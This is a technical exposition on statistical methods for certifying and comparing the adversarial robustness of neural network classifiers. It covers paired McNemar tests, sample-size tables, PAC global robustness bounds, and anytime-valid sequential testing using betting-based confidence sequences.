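n = (1.645 + 0.842)² σ²/Δ² ≈ 6.18 (ρ − Δ²)/Δ².

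In the running example, the comparison needs about 183 inputs, each tested on both networks. With separate samples, 0.4831 replaces ρ − Δ², and the comparison needs about 610 inputs per network. Pairing therefore reduces the number of robustness checks from about 1,220 to about 366, which matters when a single check can take an hour.

The 5% level applies if the engineer decided beforehand to test whether A is better. If the engineer plans to certify whichever network does better, the 5% is split between the two directions, 2.5% each, and the required paired sample rises to about 232 inputs.

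### McNemar's test

The coin-toss test from the running example, in which A won 11 of 15 disagreements, is the exact form of McNemar's test. It calculates probabilities assuming the networks are equally robust. If A is less robust, that many wins for A are even less likely, so the error level holds for the whole null hypothesis, R(A) ≤ R(B).

An approximate version of the test uses b, the number of inputs on which only A is robust, and c, the number on which only B is. It certifies A if (b − c)/√(b + c) exceeds 1.645. For 11 against 4, this gives 7/√15 = 1.81, so the approximate test certifies A, although the exact test did not. With only 15 disagreements, the normal curve approximates the distribution of coin tosses poorly, so a certificate with a stated error rate should use the exact test.

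The exact test needs somewhat more than 183 inputs for 80% power, because its whole-number threshold usually puts the real error rate below 5%. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 1,560 inputs for the same comparison, even when applied to the paired differences.

Of 183 inputs, about 20 would favour A and 7 would favour B, and the networks would agree on the other 156. The engineer has to test all 183 because nobody knows in advance where the networks will disagree.

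### Sample sizes for different gaps

The table gives the number of inputs needed for 80% power at a one-sided 5% error level. The numbers for separate samples are for the case where B is robust on 55% of inputs and A on 55% plus the gap.

| True gap | Same inputs, 15% discordance | Same inputs, 30% discordance | Separate samples, inputs per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9,270 | 18,500 | 30,500 |
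| 2 points | 2,310 | 4,630 | 7,610 |
| 5 points | 365 | 736 | 1,210 |
| 7 points | 183 | 372 | 610 |
| 10 points | 87 | 179 | 294 |

For small gaps, the number of inputs needed is nearly proportional to the discordance rate, which the engineer must guess or estimate from a small pilot sample. The engineer can reuse the pilot's inputs in the final test if the pilot showed only how often the networks disagreed, not which one did better, because the exact test has the right error level for any number of disagreements. If the pilot also showed which network was ahead and influenced the plan, its inputs can't be used in the final test.

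Certifying a gap of 1 point seems to require almost all 10,000 images in the MNIST test set if the claim is about handwritten digits in general. About 4,800 are enough for a claim about only those 10,000 images, because each image sampled without replacement leaves fewer unknown.

Undecided inputs raise all these numbers, because the required sample size then depends on the certifiable gap. If undecided inputs reduce the gap from 7 points to 4 and the discordance rate stays at 15%, the engineer needs about 570 inputs instead of 183. If they reduce it to 1 point, the engineer needs 9,270.

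### What 100 inputs can detect

Both Le and Cao and Bosman and colleagues verified 100 images per network. Solving the same formula for the gap gives the smallest difference that a given sample can detect with 80% power:

Δ = √(6.18ρ / (n + 6.18)).

With n = 100 and a discordance rate of 15%, a paired comparison needs a gap of 9.3 points. Separate samples of 100 would need a gap of about 17 points. Even 9.3 points is near the top of the range of improvements that Le and Cao found in their survey. Detecting the smallest of those improvements, about 2 points, would require about 2,200 inputs at the same discordance rate.

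A test this small can still certify a real gap by luck. Under the normal approximation, the chance is 58% for a true gap of 7 points and 13% for a true gap of 2 points. But an observed gap must exceed about 6 points to pass, so if the true gap is 2 points, every certified estimate is at least three times the true gap. People who read only about the successful comparisons would then overestimate how much networks differ.

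A sample of 100 may be enough to describe how critical radii vary within one network, but not to rank two networks whose robustness differs by a few points.

### One sample for every threshold

So far, the perturbation size has been fixed before testing. An engineer may instead want to run the tests first and then report the strongest property that the sample supports. *Individual Fairness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) does this for individual fairness, a property similar to local robustness, which requires that people who are alike in relevant respects get similar outputs. Bayesian neural networks have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed set. For each sampled person, the method looks for the largest rise in the output among similar people. It then reports the smallest tolerance that holds for every sampled person.

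The paper takes its sample size from the same formula as above, n > ln(2/δ)/(2η²), which it derives from a Chernoff bound. Strictly, that bound applies only to a tolerance fixed in advance, and the paper chooses its tolerance from the data. The conclusion still holds, and it needs far fewer samples. For the reported tolerance to fail on more than 1% of the population, all n samples must have missed the most extreme 1%. The probability of that is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299, whereas Hoeffding's formula requires 18,445 samples.

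The shortcut works because there is only one threshold to choose and every sampled input satisfies it. It does not work for comparing two networks that are each robust on about 60% of inputs, but it helps explain a method that chooses two thresholds at once.

### Probably approximately global robustness

Blohm and colleagues ask how robust a network is on inputs where it is confident. They measure confidence by the softmax function, which converts class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and take the number for the predicted class. A local test, which they call a robustness oracle, returns a radius for each input: the distance to the nearest image with a different predicted class. The network is *approximately globally robust* for a radius r and a confidence threshold κ if

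P(radius at X < r | confidence at X ≥ κ) < τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. (They write ρ for r and ε for τ.) "Probably" refers to the chance that the random sample is misleading, which they limit to δ.

A counterexample is an input with confidence of at least κ and a radius below r. If inputs are plotted as points with confidence on the horizontal axis and radius on the vertical axis, the counterexamples for each choice of κ and r fill a region in the lower right corner. The sample has to be an *ε-net*, meaning that it contains at least one point from every such region whose probability is at least τ. Any region without a sampled point then has probability below τ.

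Because there are infinitely many corner regions, the proof can't multiply the risk of missing one by the number of regions. It instead uses a concept from learning theory called the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the regions can pick out every subset. For corner regions it is 2. Given three points, any corner region that contains both the least confident one and the one with the largest radius also contains the third, so the regions can't pick out every subset. The regions can therefore divide 2s points in at most (2s)² ways, which grows slowly enough for the proof to add up the risks.

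The required sample size s satisfies

s ≥ (2 / (τ ln 2)) · [ln(1/δ′) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sτ/8))],

with s on both sides, so a computer solves it numerically. Here δ′ = δ/2, because the other half of the error probability covers the estimate of how common confident inputs are. The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every r and every κ that is not too high. If no sampled input is a counterexample, then

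P(radius at X < r | confidence at X ≥ κ) < τ/p_min,

where p_min is the smallest share of inputs that may reach the threshold κ. Above a certain confidence, the sample contains too few inputs to support the claim.

With τ = 0.0025, p_min = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the sample size is 31,635, and the theorem limits the exceptions to 5% of sufficiently confident inputs. Reducing τ to 0.0001 and p_min to 0.01 raises the sample size to 989,534 and lowers the limit to 1%.

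Blohm and colleagues emphasize that the sample size does not depend on the input dimension, the number of classes or the network. This is because the method reduces each input to two numbers before the statistical analysis, so only two-dimensional geometry matters. Sample sizes from Hoeffding's inequality are also independent of these factors, since it is applied to one number per input. The ε-net adds a guarantee for all values of r and κ at once, which takes 31,635 inputs here. For a single pair fixed in advance, 2,117 would be enough. The dimension still affects how long each local test takes. At ten seconds per input, testing 31,635 inputs would take 88 hours.

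### Results and assumptions

Blohm and colleagues trained 40 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, half with ordinary training and half with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. The largest had about 9.5 million parameters. They ran 230 trials, using either PGD or the bound-propagation verifier auto_LiRPA as the local test. For each confidence level, they took the smallest radius in the sample as the bound and checked it on 10,000 separate test images. Average running times ranged from 0.2 minutes to about five hours on one desktop computer.

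In 211 of the 230 trials, the guarantee held on the test images at every confidence level. Many of the 19 exceptions may have come from particular splits of the data. Excluding the trials from those splits leaves 5 exceptions in 180 trials, or 2.8%, against a nominal 1%. Choosing which splits to exclude after seeing the results favors the method. But the check is also noisy, because at the highest confidence levels it may use about 100 test images, and two bad ones are enough to violate the 1% limit.

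The meaning of the guarantee depends on the local test. The radius auto_LiRPA returns may be too small but, barring program errors, is never too large, so its guarantee holds for the network's true robustness. PGD returns the distance to the nearest adversarial example it finds, but a nearer one may exist. The theorem then limits only how often PGD will find an adversarial example within r, which is a weaker claim. The bounds from 989,534 inputs, including all those on CIFAR-10, are of this weaker kind. Both tests check for a change in the predicted class, so an input the network consistently misclassifies counts as robust.

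The theorem also requires independent draws from the distribution of inputs that the network will receive. Blohm and colleagues did not have 989,534 such images, so they drew repeatedly from a held-out fifth of the training data (10,000 images for CIFAR-10) and added random noise to each draw. Each original image appeared about 99 times on average.

Blohm and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for inputs sampled from a distribution that differs from the real one. Let Λ be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any set of inputs. The limit becomes (τ + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). If Λ is half a percentage point, the 5% limit rises to about 17%, and the 1% limit rises above 100% and guarantees nothing. Noise spread over thousands of pixel values is easy to detect, so the distance between noisy and clean images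 is probably close to 1. The proof needs only the distributions of confidence and radius to be similar. They may well be, but Blohm and colleagues don't estimate how similar they are. The good results on test images are therefore evidence that the method works in practice, but they don't confirm that its stated error rate applies.

Blohm and colleagues also report that the bounds clearly distinguish adversarially trained networks from ordinary ones. This is a useful description, but it doesn't certify that A is more robust than B, because each network gets only a lower bound, and a low bound for B may come from a single unusual input. The confidence levels also aren't comparable between networks. The paired test directly compares two networks at one perturbation size. For a gap of 7 points, it needs a few hundred inputs instead of tens of thousands.

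## Stopping early without losing the guarantee

The paired test needs about 183 inputs if A leads by 7 points and 9,270 if it leads by 1 point, but the engineer doesn't know the gap beforehand. With the intervals described so far, looking at the interval after each input and stopping once it looks decisive raises the error rate above the stated 5%. Stopping early could save weeks, though, if each robustness check takes an hour.

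A *stopping rule* determines from the results so far whether to test another input. A method is *anytime-valid* if its error guarantee holds at every sample size at once, and therefore under any stopping rule. Most of the examples below track the robustness R of network A alone, but the same methods work for the difference in robustness between two networks.

### Why repeated checking raises the error rate

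At any one sample size, a 95% interval misses the true value in up to 5% of runs. The runs that miss at 50 inputs only partly overlap with those that miss at 100, so the share of runs with at least one miss is larger than the share at either size alone. An engineer who stops at the first result that looks decisive tends to stop at one of these misses.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how much repeated testing raises the false positive rate. In one of their cases, a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, with a two-sided 5% test after every toss. The Statistics in Seattle blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reproduces their table with 10,000 simulated runs per entry and matches it to about one significant figure. The test gave a false positive in 17% of runs within 50 tosses, 23% within 100 and 26% within 150.

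The coin figures also apply to networks, because McNemar's exact test treats each input on which the networks disagree as a coin toss. If A and B are equally robust and the engineer runs the test after every disagreement, up to 100, the probability of declaring one network better is about 23%. If the networks disagree on 15% of inputs, reaching 100 disagreements takes about 670 inputs.

Comparing more models makes the problem worse. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 items. They compared every pair at 200 equally spaced looks, with a standard correction for the number of pairs. At a nominal level of 5%, McNemar's exact test produced at least one false ranking in 30% of runs, and the normal approximation in 51%. With a single look planned in advance, both procedures erred in less than 4% of runs, so the repeated looks caused the excess. Exact ties are the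 hardest case. With gaps of 0.4 points between the models, the error rates fell to 4.6% and 11.7%.

If sampling continues without limit, a false result becomes certain, because the error of the average keeps fluctuating relative to its standard error and eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of it. *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) proves that the error crosses any boundary of Hoeffding's form with probability 1. In the paper's simulation of 1,000 random walks, about 25% crossed the 5% Hoeffding boundary within 100,000 steps.

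### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that allows a look after every observation. The engineer first names two specific values, r₀ and r₁. Suppose a customer would refuse network A if it were robust on only 50% of inputs and would want it at 60%. After n inputs, k of them robust, the *likelihood ratio* is

L = (r₁/r₀)^k × ((1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀))^(n − k).

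The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the results are if R = r₁ than if R = r₀. It starts at 1. With r₀ = 0.5 and r₁ = 0.6, each robust input multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each non-robust input by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

The test stops in favour of r₁ when L reaches (1 − β)/α and in favour of r₀ when L falls to β/(1 − α). α is the accepted probability of wrongly choosing r₁, and β is the accepted probability of wrongly choosing r₀. For α = 5% and β = 20%, the thresholds are 16 and about 0.21.

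Every sequence of results that ends at the upper threshold is at least 16 times as probable under r₁ as under r₀. Together, these sequences have a probability of about 80% under r₁, so their total probability under r₀ is at most about 80%/16 = 5%. These totals include sequences of every length, so checking the results repeatedly requires no further correction.

By Wald's approximations, the test uses about 95 inputs on average if R is 60% and about 66 if R is 50%. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates needs about 153.

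The test is less useful when R lies between the two values. If R is 55%, the ratio has almost no tendency to rise or fall, so the test takes about 106 inputs and favours 60% about 36% of the time. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) call this range the indifference region, and consider the test sound only if the user accepts either answer there. The test also only chooses between two values and does not give an interval for R.

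### A fixed number of planned looks

Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a trial before it ends. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes McPherson's two-page note, which made the solution accessible to doctors. McPherson showed that ten looks at a trial raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that requiring a p-value below 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. (The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of results at least as extreme as those observed.) Ten looks raise the error rate more here than 50 looks at a coin do because the first few tosses can never be extreme enough to reject the null hypothesis.

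Dividing 5% by ten would give a stricter threshold of 0.5%. That threshold is valid however the looks relate to each other, but it is unnecessarily strict when successive looks share most of their data. McPherson's threshold accounts for this overlap.

The same division works for Hoeffding's inequality. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) splits an error probability δ equally over T possible sample sizes, which gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

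R̂ₙ − R ≤ √(ln(T/δ) / (2n)) for every n up to T,

where R̂ₙ is the robust share of the first n inputs. The engineer may then stop at any of these sample sizes for any reason. For T = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the margin is 1.8 times as wide as for a single look.

Later schemes divide the allowed error unequally among the looks. O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds (1979) are very strict at early looks and close to the usual threshold at the last look. Lan and DeMets (1983) let researchers choose the timing of looks as the trial proceeds, if they specify in advance how much of the 5% they may use by each stage. All these plans assume a maximum sample size. If the last planned look is inconclusive, the engineer can't add another thousand inputs and test again at the same level.

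### Bounds without a maximum sample size

The *adaptive Hoeffding inequality* of Zhao and colleagues removes that limit. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, use a two-sided version to test networks on randomly drawn perturbations. With probability at least 1 − δ, R̂ₙ stays within

ε(n) = √([0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8] / n)

of R at every n.

The formula comes from dividing the sample sizes into blocks, each ending about 10% later than it starts. Results within a block share most of their samples, so one slightly wider bound covers them all. The error probability δ is then divided among the blocks instead of among every separate n, with later blocks getting smaller shares so that infinitely many shares still add up to δ. The double logarithm appears because the number of blocks grows like the logarithm of n, and the bound depends on the logarithm of each block's share.

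This term grows so slowly that, at δ = 5%, the margin rises only from 1.77 times Hoeffding's at 100 inputs to 1.87 times at a million. Zhao and colleagues also prove that a smooth boundary would eventually fail for some distributions if it grew any more slowly than the double logarithm requires.

Like Hoeffding's inequality, the adaptive version assumes the largest possible variance. Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert (2008), in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*, use the variance in the data instead. If s is the standard deviation of the scores so far, the *empirical Bernstein bound* for a single look is

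|R̂ₙ − R| ≤ s √(2 ln(3/δ)/n) + 3 ln(3/δ)/n.

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, and the first is small when the scores vary little. At 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the margin for a network robust on 99% of inputs is 2.1 points, compared with 4.3 from Hoeffding's inequality. For a network robust on 62%, the margin is 5.6 points, so estimating the variance gives a worse bound than Hoeffding's.

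To allow a look after every input, the engineer can replace δ with δ/(n(n + 1)) at the nth look, since these shares add up to δ. Mnih and colleagues also group the looks into growing blocks, which wastes less of δ. They tested rules that stop once an average is known to within 10% of its own value. For yes-or-no outcomes with probability μ, their rules needed fewer samples than rules based on Hoeffding's inequality by a factor of roughly 1/μ, so estimating a 1% failure rate would take about a hundredth as many. At intermediate probabilities, where the variance is largest, one of the Hoeffding rules sometimes did better than their basic rule.

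### Betting against a candidate value

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one per sample size, that all simultaneously contain the true value with the stated probability. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2022) constructs one from imaginary bets. For each candidate value m, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that R = m. If the gambler wins a lot of money, m is probably not the true value.

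Let Xₜ be 1 if the network is robust on the tth input and 0 otherwise. Before seeing the result, the gambler chooses a bet λₜ using only earlier results. The wealth then changes to

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(Xₜ − m)), with K₀ = 1.

A positive λₜ increases wealth when the input is robust, and a negative λₜ increases it when the input isn't. Wealth never falls below zero as long as λₜ stays between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m.

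If R = m, then Xₜ − m averages zero whatever happened earlier. The factor 1 + λₜ(Xₜ − m) therefore averages 1, and no betting strategy can make the gambler richer on average. If R is below m and the bets are positive, the factor averages less than 1. So a gambler who makes only positive bets has expected wealth of at most 1 whenever the null hypothesis R ≤ m is true.

The same holds if the gambler uses the results so far to decide when to quit, because quitting is the same as setting every later λₜ to zero. The gambler's wealth is an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis is true, no matter when the gambler stops.

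Now suppose that the gambler quits as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, or after N inputs if it never does. The expected wealth on quitting is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it is 1/α or more is at most α. This is true for every N, however large, which gives *Ville's inequality*:

P(Kₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

At α = 5%, a gambler betting against the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units.

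The engineer runs one such game for every m between 0 and 1, and permanently rejects m once its gambler's wealth reaches 20. The confidence set at any time contains the values not yet rejected. It excludes the true value R only if the wealth of the gambler betting against R has reached 20, and the probability of that ever happening is at most 5%. The other gamblers bet against false values, and rejecting a false value is not an error, so running infinitely many games requires no correction.

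The table follows three gamblers who always bet λ = 0.4.

| Input | Result | Wealth against m = 0.3 | Wealth against m = 0.5 | Wealth against m = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robust | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| 2 | robust | 1.64 | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| 3 | not robust | 1.44 | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| 4 | robust | 1.85 | 1.38 | 1.01 |
| 5 | robust | 2.36 | 1.66 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 62 robust in total | 34,000 | 16.9 | 0.004 |

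After 100 inputs, the engineer can reject 0.3. The gambler against 0.5 has 16.9 units, so 0.5 stays in the set unless that gambler reached 20 earlier in the run. The gambler against 0.496 has exactly 20 units, so 0.496 is the lower limit for R.

For m = 0.5, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8, the same as in Wald's test of 60% against 50%. With yes-or-no scores, a fixed bet always gives the likelihood ratio between m and some other value. Betting extends Wald's idea to every m at once, and to scores with any value between 0 and 1.

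### Choosing the bets

To get an upper limit as well, the engineer gives half a unit to a gambler who bets 0.4 and half to one who bets −0.4, and adds up their wealth. The table below compares this interval with two others when 62% of the tested inputs are robust. The betting column does not account for values rejected earlier in the run.

| Inputs | Exact binomial, valid for one look | Betting, valid at every look | Adaptive Hoeffding, valid at every look |
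|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52–72% | 48–76% | 38–86% |
| 1,000 | 59–65% | 56–67% | 54–70% |

At 100 inputs, the betting interval is only slightly wider than the 48–76% that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single look. At 1,000 inputs, its advantage over the adaptive Hoeffding interval is smaller, because a bet of 0.4 is then too large. A gambler betting against a value close to R has only a slight edge, so large bets lose more in the bad rounds than they regain in the good ones. With bets fixed at 0.4, the interval would stop narrowing at about 57–66%.

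An extreme bet can ruin a gambler immediately. For example, a gambler who bets λ = 2 against m = 0.5 stakes everything on the next input and cannot continue if the result is non-robust.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas choose each bet based on the results so far. In their simulations, this gave much narrower intervals than Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein methods. Khosravi and Huo instead average the wealth of five gamblers, who stake between 3% and 50% of their money each time. The average of several e-processes is also an e-process, so the engineer doesn't have to guess the best bet. In the simulation of six tied models, their betting method produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs, even with 200 looks at the results.

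Poorly chosen bets make the interval wider but never invalid. The engineer must choose each bet before seeing the result it applies to, and must use the results in the order the inputs were drawn. When verifiers run in parallel, easy inputs tend to finish first, so the first 50 results to arrive may overstate robustness. To get a valid lower limit, the engineer can wait for the slow inputs or score them as zero.

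For a claim about a fixed test set of N images, the engineer can use a tighter version of the game. If the whole set averages m and the first t − 1 scores add up to S, the remaining images must average

mₜ = (Nm − S) / (N − t + 1).

The gambler bets against mₜ instead of m, and the interval shrinks faster as testing proceeds.

### Verifying until the interval is narrow enough

*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) presented an early method that combined verification with a stopping rule. The method fixes one input and samples networks from the distribution over weights. The unknown p is the probability that a sampled network's prediction changes somewhere in a region around that input. Statistically, this is the same problem as sampling inputs for one network, since each draw gives a yes-or-no answer and may need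 a slow verification run.

Their algorithm looks for an estimate within θ of p, with an error probability of at most γ:

1. Calculate n_C = ln(2/γ)/(2θ²), the sample size from the Chernoff bound.
2. Draw a network, verify it and update the estimate.
3. Compute an ordinary interval [a, b] for p with error probability α, which is smaller than γ.
4. Use this interval in Massart's bound, which needs fewer samples when p is near 0 or 1. If b is below one half, the bound is n_M = (2/(9θ²)) ln(2/(γ − α)) (3b + θ)(3(1 − b) − θ).
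5. Stop if the number of draws has reached the smaller of n_C and n_M. Otherwise return to step 2.

With θ = γ = 0.075 and α = 0.05, the Chernoff bound requires 292 samples. Massart's bound requires at most 171 if the interval lies below 10%, and at most 181 if it lies above 90%. The Chernoff bound requires fewer samples than Massart's between about 23% and 79%. Statistical verification took 120 seconds per image on average.

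The interval in step 3 is valid at one sample size, but the algorithm recomputes it after every draw. Budde and colleagues explain that this kind of procedure is unsound because the estimate and the width of the interval are correlated. A chance run of similar results near the start moves the estimate towards 0 or 1 and narrows the interval, so sampling tends to stop when the estimate is too extreme. They found that only two of ten tools that sample until they reach a target precision used a sound method by default.

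Budde and colleagues accept a two-step version, which they credit to *On the sequential massart algorithm for statistical model checking* (Jegourel, Sun and Dong, 2018). This version allocates part of the error budget to one rough interval, calculates the sample size from that interval, and doesn't revise it after every draw. Cardelli and colleagues' algorithm keeps revising the sample size, so its 7.5% error guarantee does not follow from the bounds it uses.

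In practice the damage is probably small, because those bounds are loose. If p is 50%, the algorithm will almost always take all 292 samples. The standard error is then 2.9 points, and the probability of an error of more than 7.5 points is about 1%. The published estimates may well be as accurate as the paper states, but a certificate needs a proof. The algorithm could provide one by using a confidence sequence for p and stopping when the sequence lies within θ of the estimate on both sides.

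Budde and colleagues recommend the simpler alternative of fixing the sample size in advance from the worst case of the exact binomial interval. For a margin of 1 percentage point at 95% confidence, that takes 9,701 samples, a little over half as many as Hoeffding's inequality requires.

### What early stopping costs

At a given sample size, an anytime-valid interval is wider than a good ordinary one. In the example with 100 inputs, the betting interval is 28 points wide and the exact binomial interval is 20. An engineer who can test only 100 inputs and won't check the results before the end should therefore use the ordinary interval. Khosravi and Huo acknowledge that fixed-sample methods also certify more at an early look planned in advance.

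Early stopping is most useful when the network is better than expected. A fixed test planned to distinguish 60% from 50% uses 153 inputs whatever the true value is. A gambler betting 0.4 against 50% reaches 20 units after about 149 inputs on average if R is 60%, 106 if it is 62% and 30 if it is 80%.

The share of robust inputs when testing stops is also a biased estimate of R. Suppose an engineer tests one input, stops if the network is robust there, and otherwise tests one more. If R is 62%, the final share is 100% with probability 0.62, 50% with probability 0.38 × 0.62 ≈ 0.24, and zero otherwise. Its average is 74%, 12 points above R.

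The same thing happens with the gambler betting against 50%. Stopping at 50 inputs requires at least 35 robust ones, so the estimate is at least 70% even though R is 62%. A run that lasts nearly 200 inputs can stop with an estimate of only 59%. The interval from the confidence sequence still contains R with at least 95% probability whenever the engineer stops, so a certificate should give that interval instead of the raw share. Anyone who needs an unbiased estimate can test a fresh sample of a size fixed in advance.

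## Sequential comparison of two or more networks

An engineer comparing A and B wants to stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough, even though the verifier and the attack leave some inputs undecided. No published paper appears to provide a complete method for this. Blohm and colleagues certify one network at a time. Zhang and colleagues sample adaptively, but they also consider a single network, and only against randomly drawn perturbations. Khosravi and Huo compare many models using anytime-valid bets, but in their setting every model has an exact score on every item. The procedure below combines Khosravi and Huo's bets with the lower and upper bounds from published work on proofs and attacks.

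### The procedure

A network is *broken* at an input if it misclassifies the input or an attack finds an adversarial example. To test the claim that A is more robust than B, the engineer counts A as robust at an input only if the verifier proves it, and counts B as robust unless it is broken there. The input's score is A's value minus B's.

| | B broken | B not broken |
|---|---|---|
| A proved robust | +1 | 0 |
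| A not proved robust | 0 | −1 |

Undecided inputs therefore always count against the claim. The claim that B is more robust has a separate score, computed with the networks' roles reversed. For each claim, a separate gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the claim is true.

1. Draw an input at random, independently of the earlier ones.
2. Attack both networks, and try to prove robustness wherever the attack fails.
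3. Compute the score for each claim.
4. Multiply each gambler's wealth by 1 + λ × score, where the bet λ is between 0 and 1 and was chosen before the input was drawn.
5. Certify A if the gambler betting on A has reached 40 units, and B if the other gambler has. Stop as well if the gap is shown to be negligible or the budget has run out. Otherwise return to step 1.

To show that the gap is negligible, the engineer first chooses a margin m, such as 2 percentage points. Two more gamblers then join, the first betting that the gap is below m and the second that it is above −m. The first uses V, the largest difference consistent with the results, which counts A as robust unless broken and B as robust only if proved. The first gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ(m − V) and the second's by 1 + λ(m + Z), where Z is the score from the table. The engineer declares the gap negligible once both have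 reached 40 units. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) also builds sequential equivalence tests from e-processes that multiply one factor per observation.

The threshold is 40 instead of 20 because two verdicts can be false at the same time. If the networks are equally robust, it is wrong to certify either one. If A leads by more than m, it is wrong to certify B or to call the gap negligible. Each false verdict has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being reached, so the chance of reaching either one is at most 5%. An engineer who decided in advance to test only whether A is better can use a threshold of 20.

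The budget limit is necessary because some comparisons would otherwise never end. With 4% of inputs undecided for each network, A's true lead of 7 points can shrink to a certifiable gap of −1, so the gambler betting on A tends to lose money. The comparison can't end with a finding that the gap is negligible either, because a 7-point gap isn't. Undecided inputs also limit how small a margin the engineer can use. With 3% undecided for each network, the largest and smallest gaps consistent with the results are 6 points apart, so no amount of sampling can show that the gap is within 2 points of zero.

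Showing that a gap is negligible takes many inputs, even when none are undecided. If two equally robust networks disagree on 15% of inputs and the margin is 2 percentage points, each of the two gamblers needs about 2,800 inputs on average.

### Why conservative scoring keeps the error guarantee

Let D be the true paired difference on an input and Z the conservative score. Z is never larger than D, because a valid proof means that A is robust on that input and a valid adversarial example means that B isn't.

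A second, hypothetical gambler knows every true difference D and places the same bets. Each input multiplies this gambler's wealth by 1 + λD, which is at least 1 + λZ, so the engineer's gambler never has more money than the second.

If A is no more robust than B, the expected value of D on each new input is at most zero, whatever happened earlier. The imaginary gambler's wealth is then an e-process, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The engineer's gambler can reach 1/α only if the imaginary one has too, so the probability of a false certificate is also at most α.

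The guarantee holds regardless of which inputs stay undecided, even if they are all unusually hard images or images on which the two networks disagree. The engineer can also change the time limit partway through, or run the verifier for longer on an old undecided input, because the updated score is still no larger than D. However, the engineer must include every input drawn and must not revise a bet after seeing the result it applied to. A false proof from the verifier would also break the guarantee, because it can make Z larger than D.

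### How many inputs the comparison takes

Let p₊ be the probability of a score of +1 and p₋ the probability of a score of −1. With a constant bet λ, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows on average by

g = p₊ ln(1 + λ) + p₋ ln(1 − λ)

per input. Setting the derivative p₊/(1 + λ) − p₋/(1 − λ) to zero gives the best bet,

λ = (p₊ − p₋) / (p₊ + p₋).

This is the certifiable gap divided by the probability that the score is not zero. Khosravi and Huo give the same formula for models with exact scores. The logarithm of the wealth starts at 0 and must reach ln(1/α), so the average number of inputs is about

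ln(1/α) / g.

In the running example, with no undecided inputs, p₊ is 0.11 and p₋ is 0.04, so the best bet is 0.07/0.15 ≈ 0.467. The growth rate is 0.11 × 0.383 − 0.04 × 0.629 ≈ 0.0170, and ln 20 ≈ 2.996, so certifying A at α = 5% takes about 176 inputs. The true average is slightly higher because the last win usually raises the wealth above 20. The wealth can exceed 20 by a factor of at most 1.467, so the average is between 176 and 199. Testing both directions raises the threshold to 40, and the formula then gives 217 inputs.

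This is close to the 183 inputs that a fixed-size test needs for 80% power. But if A leads by 10 points with the same discordance rate, the best bet certifies A after about 82 inputs on average, while a fixed-size test planned for a 7-point lead still uses 183. The standard deviation of the run length is about 140 inputs in the 7-point example, so the budget should be well above the average.

The engineer doesn't know the best bet beforehand, so Khosravi and Huo use five gamblers, who stake 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50% of their wealth. Their average wealth is always at least a fifth of the most successful gambler's. The average therefore reaches 20 units no later than that gambler reaches 100, which would take at most about 300 inputs on average in the running example. The engineer can also set each bet from the results so far, by dividing the average score by the average squared score.

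If the gambler bets more than roughly twice the best amount, the growth rate is negative and wealth tends to zero however long the test continues. Khosravi and Huo calculate that all five of their gamblers lose money if the gap is below 1.5% of the discordance rate. At 15% discordance, that is a gap of less than a quarter of a percentage point, which few engineers would care about.

### Closer verification or more inputs

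Undecided inputs make the comparison much longer. If 3% of inputs are undecided for each network, the certifiable gap is 1 percentage point in the worst case. If the missing proofs are all on inputs where only A is robust, and the missed attacks are all on inputs where neither network is robust, p₊ falls to 0.08 and p₋ rises to 0.07. The best bet is then 0.067, the growth rate is 0.000334, and the comparison needs about 9,000 inputs.

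Other arrangements of the same undecided inputs give values between about 5,400 and 12,600. The table uses the middle case, with a discordance rate of 15% throughout.

| Undecided, each network | p₊ | p₋ | Certifiable gap | Average inputs with the best bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 7 points | 176 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5 points | 353 |
| 2% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 3 points | 992 |
| 3% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1 point | 8,980 |
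| 3.5% | 0.075 | 0.075 | none | no limit |

For small gaps, the growth rate is roughly the squared certifiable gap divided by twice the discordance rate, so tripling the gap reduces the number of inputs needed about ninefold. Reducing the share of undecided inputs from 3% to 2% triples the gap, which makes the reduction worthwhile even if each input then takes several times as long.

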